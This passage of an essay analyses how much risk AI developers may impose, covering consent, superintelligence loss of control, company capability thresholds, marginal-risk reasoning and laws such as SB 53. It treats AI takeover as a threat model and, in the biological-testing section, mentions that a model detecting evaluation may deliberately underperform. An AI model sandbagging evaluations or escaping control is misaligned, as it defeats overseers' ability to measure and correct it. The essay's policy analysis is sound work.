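On Smith's normic account, the level of risk depends on how much special explanation the catastrophe would need. If engineers had a reliable method of alignment, an AI that turned on people would be as abnormal as a toaster that burned down a house. But Marks says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Christiano expects that people will permanently lose control of a superintelligence if they build one without more robust alignment. If he is right, keeping control would need special explanation, rather than losing it. The risk of losing control would then rank even higher on Smith's extended scale than the risk of death from a single bullet in six chambers.

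Losing control would not necessarily kill everyone, though, and Vermeer's four requirements suggest that extinction would need a good deal of explaining. But an AI working as designed would meet most of these requirements, whereas Smith's toaster fire resulted from mishaps. Companies are trying to build AI that can plan, persuade and act without supervision. The aim of killing everyone would be harder to explain, unless unreliable training can produce almost any aim. If that makes survival and extinction equally normal outcomes, extinction has an abnormality of 0, and building the superintelligence infringes everyone's rights.

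The normic account gives a different verdict on weaker models. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. If one of them did, that would call for an explanation. The account can therefore permit companies to release today's models while forbidding them to build a superintelligence by the same methods. However, it faces the same difficulty here as with the engineered bacterium, because LeCun presumably thinks a takeover would be bizarre and Christiano expects one, and the account has no way to take a position between them.

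Better alignment could also make the account too lenient. Suppose researchers found a method that normally works but fails for some identifiable reason in one case out of a hundred. A catastrophe would need explaining, so the launch might infringe no normic right, even though it would give everyone a 1 percent chance of dying. Forbidding the launch would require Smith's additional right against high probabilities.

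The knowledge view gives a similar result more easily. A developer who agrees with Hubinger clearly doesn't know that her work will kill nobody. One who agrees with LeCun might know this, but only if LeCun is right.

### Asking eight billion people

In his 2026 reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper makes a comparison with surgery but doesn't discuss consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient against her will, even if the operation would greatly improve her prospects. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overriding them on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests would be paternalism that might kill them.

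Still, Häggström doesn't demand that everyone consent, because one person could then stop any project that affected the whole world, and most technological progress would end. Hansson, whom he cites, thinks anything less than unanimous consent shouldn't count as informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. Häggström instead asked in 2025 for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2026 he suggested that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population was a reasonable minimum.

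Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars. Nobody held a world vote on those, and requiring one would probably have been a mistake. But their makers weren't telling the public that the product had a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. Whether consent is needed can reasonably depend on the size of the risk, just as a doctor needs a signature for heart surgery but not for taking someone's temperature.

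Majority approval of frontier AI development would make the decision fairer, but unlike a patient's consent, it can't waive the rights of everyone put at risk. If 60 percent of a hospital's patients vote for a dangerous operation on everyone, the surgeon still may not operate on the other 40 percent. On a view that gives each person a right against high risks, the people who voted no would keep that right, and so would children, who couldn't vote. Those who voted yes could complain that a ban denies them a treatment that might save their lives. Most rights theorists would answer that a patient has no right to a treatment that may kill other people.

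## The risk thresholds AI developers and lawmakers use

Most large AI companies have promised to limit the risks they impose. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The commitments, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also require the companies to explain how they chose these thresholds and to take advice from their home governments. The companies agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

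This resembles a wrongness threshold, since it makes no exception for models with great benefits. But the commitments are voluntary, and companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its estimated risk, as most have done. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds.

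### Thresholds without probabilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers extra safeguards. It does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

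In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore changed what the company did without anyone having to estimate the probability of a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also revising the framework itself. Developers that set their own thresholds can change them as their models get close to reaching them.

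In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to version 3.1 of its framework. These trigger some precautions before a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level". Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Version 3.0 set the critical level for cyberattacks at the point where a model helps enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition doesn't specify how much expected harm counts as severe.

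Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. The automated research threshold applies, for example, if AI doubles the speed of AI progress. For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. For known types of weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't quantify "strong" or "significantly", and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

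These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them alone. It committed to more in its earlier policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing, which is weaker than what it agreed to in Seoul.

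In conventional risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it estimates the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this order and finds that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established frameworks. A capability threshold lets a developer act without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. That is useful if nobody can agree on an acceptable probability, but it does not settle whether the safeguards are good enough.

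### From expected harm to a capability

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate how capable a model must be to pose more risk than that. The developer would use this estimate to help choose a capability threshold, but would not decide whether to release a model based on the estimate alone.

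Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to carry this out for all developers at once. They want a common minimum that outsiders can check, because a company with strict thresholds is under pressure to match a rival with loose ones. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected harm in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm if it does. They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack.

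Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 ransomware attacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5 percent, the expected harm rises by $160 million to $360 million. This increase also depends on who can use the model. If offering it only to vetted customers cuts criminals' use by 90 percent, the added harm falls to $16 million.

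Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. To keep that increase below $1 billion, a figure they take from California's AI law, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them.

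The researchers call these figures illustrative, and the inputs are weak. They assumed both how the harm divides among types of attack and what effect restricting access would have, and they left out the help AI gives defenders. About $50 billion of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. But even if defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that harm from unrestricted release exceeds $1 billion is much more reliable than the exact total.

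### One success in ten attempts

They propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network using a fixed amount of computation. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require any precautions the company may have taken with Mythos Preview, the more capable model.

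Anterola and colleagues chose "more than zero" partly because they thought a threshold such as a 5 percent success rate would be harder to defend. Their choice would have appealed to Nozick, since the line marks a real change in what models can do. But the test still depends on an arbitrary number, the number of attempts, which largely determines which models cross the line. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 50.

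To avoid relying on a single lucky success, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero (for one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 percent), so the requirement has no effect. A rule that guarded against luck would need a minimum success rate above zero, which someone would have to choose.

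### Too little evidence about biological attacks

The same formula doesn't yet give a figure for biological weapons. Cyberattacks by criminals are frequent enough that researchers can check their estimates against records. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues put their frequency at effectively zero. Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no records to check those estimates against.

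The available tests are also a poor measure of how much a model raises the risk of an attack, because most examine what the model knows, while the harder stages of an attack require materials and practical laboratory skill. An attack's chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker without AI would get the planning right half the time, help with planning could at most double the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and specialised biological software are weakening the practical barriers too.

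Trials with people measure the real danger more closely, but they show no clear trend. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the warning level of 2 the company had set beforehand. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model that detects that it is being tested may also deliberately do badly.

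Anterola and colleagues don't set a threshold, but they describe what one might look like once better evidence exists. For instance, it could apply if a model doubled an attack's chance of success at the stages that now hold attackers back. Such a threshold would not limit how much risk a model adds, because that depends on how likely a successful attack already was. If the yearly chance is one in a million, doubling it adds one in a million, but if the chance is one in 100, doubling it adds 10,000 times as much.

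### What rivals already offer

Any claim that a model adds risk needs a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology, and Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its novel weapons threshold. Both baselines are fixed, but a developer can instead compare its model with what its rivals currently offer. Companies usually call that difference in risk marginal risk.

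There is a good reason to consider the help that rivals' models already give criminals. If a new model would give them only the same help, withholding it may prevent hardly any attacks. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It gave this as its reason for dropping an earlier commitment to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did.

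But small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 0.1 percent a year without AI, and several companies take turns releasing models. Each new model raises the chance by a tenth compared with the best model already available. After 24 releases, the chance is

0.1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 0.98%

or almost ten times what it was at the start. Every company can truthfully say that its model made only a small difference. With a fixed baseline and a rule against doubling the risk, the seventh release would have been the last.

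Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because two companies with equally dangerous models can each treat the other's model as unavoidable and keep selling their own, although together they could remove the danger. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and the company relies on a marginal comparison to go ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. These requirements make the company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't limit the total risk.

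### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws could set such a ceiling for everyone, but the main ones so far don't specify a probability. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 requires developers to publish their risk assessments and safeguards, and the RAISE Act requires them to disclose safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents.

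The figures in the definition set how large a harm must be for a developer to consider it, but not how improbable it must be. Suppose one model has a one-in-100 chance each year of helping someone kill 60 people, and another has a one-in-10-million chance. The definition doesn't specify whether either risk is acceptable. Britain's safety regulator, by contrast, set a limit of one in 5,000 a year on the probability of an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people.

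A definition based on size also puts a disaster that kills 60 people in the same category as one that kills everyone. Under the rule for American dams, the disaster that kills everyone would have to be about 130 million times less probable.

The damage from a single incident is easy to confuse with expected harm. SB 53's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with expected harm over a year. Ten thousand frauds that cost $100,000 each add up to $1 billion, though none of them is a catastrophe. Conversely, a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of only $100 million, although the disaster would be a hundred times larger than SB 53's figure. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure only as a rough guide.

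SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. As Anterola and colleagues point out, it penalises a company for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that applies to everyone. A company that promises little therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

Jackson and colleagues explain that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must model how harm could occur and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

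### Should the law require a number?

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risks should be quantified. A capability test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm or whether the safeguards are proportionate. Terms such as "meaningful uplift" are also too vague to enforce consistently. Making even an unreliable numerical estimate requires people to state their assumptions, and numbers would let regulators compare AI with other hazards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Regulators would have to turn those words into a probability before comparing them with a limit for dams or reactors.

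Nuclear engineers also once had little experience to go on. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the 1975 study but explain why AI is harder to analyze. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has thought of, and its successor may be released before the analysis is finished.

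A binding limit would also give developers a reason to choose convenient assumptions. Using Anterola and colleagues' figures, a company that assumes its safeguards cut criminals' access to 3 percent would estimate the added harm at about $2 billion a year, which is above their reference level. If it assumed 1 percent, the estimate would fall to $0.7 billion and the company would pass. To check the assumption, an auditor would need good data on how often criminals get past the safeguards, which may not be public.

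In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, but this is not an objection to a numerical limit. The probability that a dam fails also depends on how people build and maintain it, and a limit gives them a reason to do both well.

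The uncertainty matters most near the limit. Suppose the law allowed at most a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Only models with estimated risks between one in 100 and one in 10,000 would be in doubt, and the law would have to say whether the developer or the regulator bears the burden of proof for them. Estimates for biological attacks could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, so almost every model might be in doubt. A legislature could reasonably start with numerical limits for cyberattacks. For biological attacks, it could require developers to publish their estimates, and it could keep the capability thresholds until someone can test those estimates.
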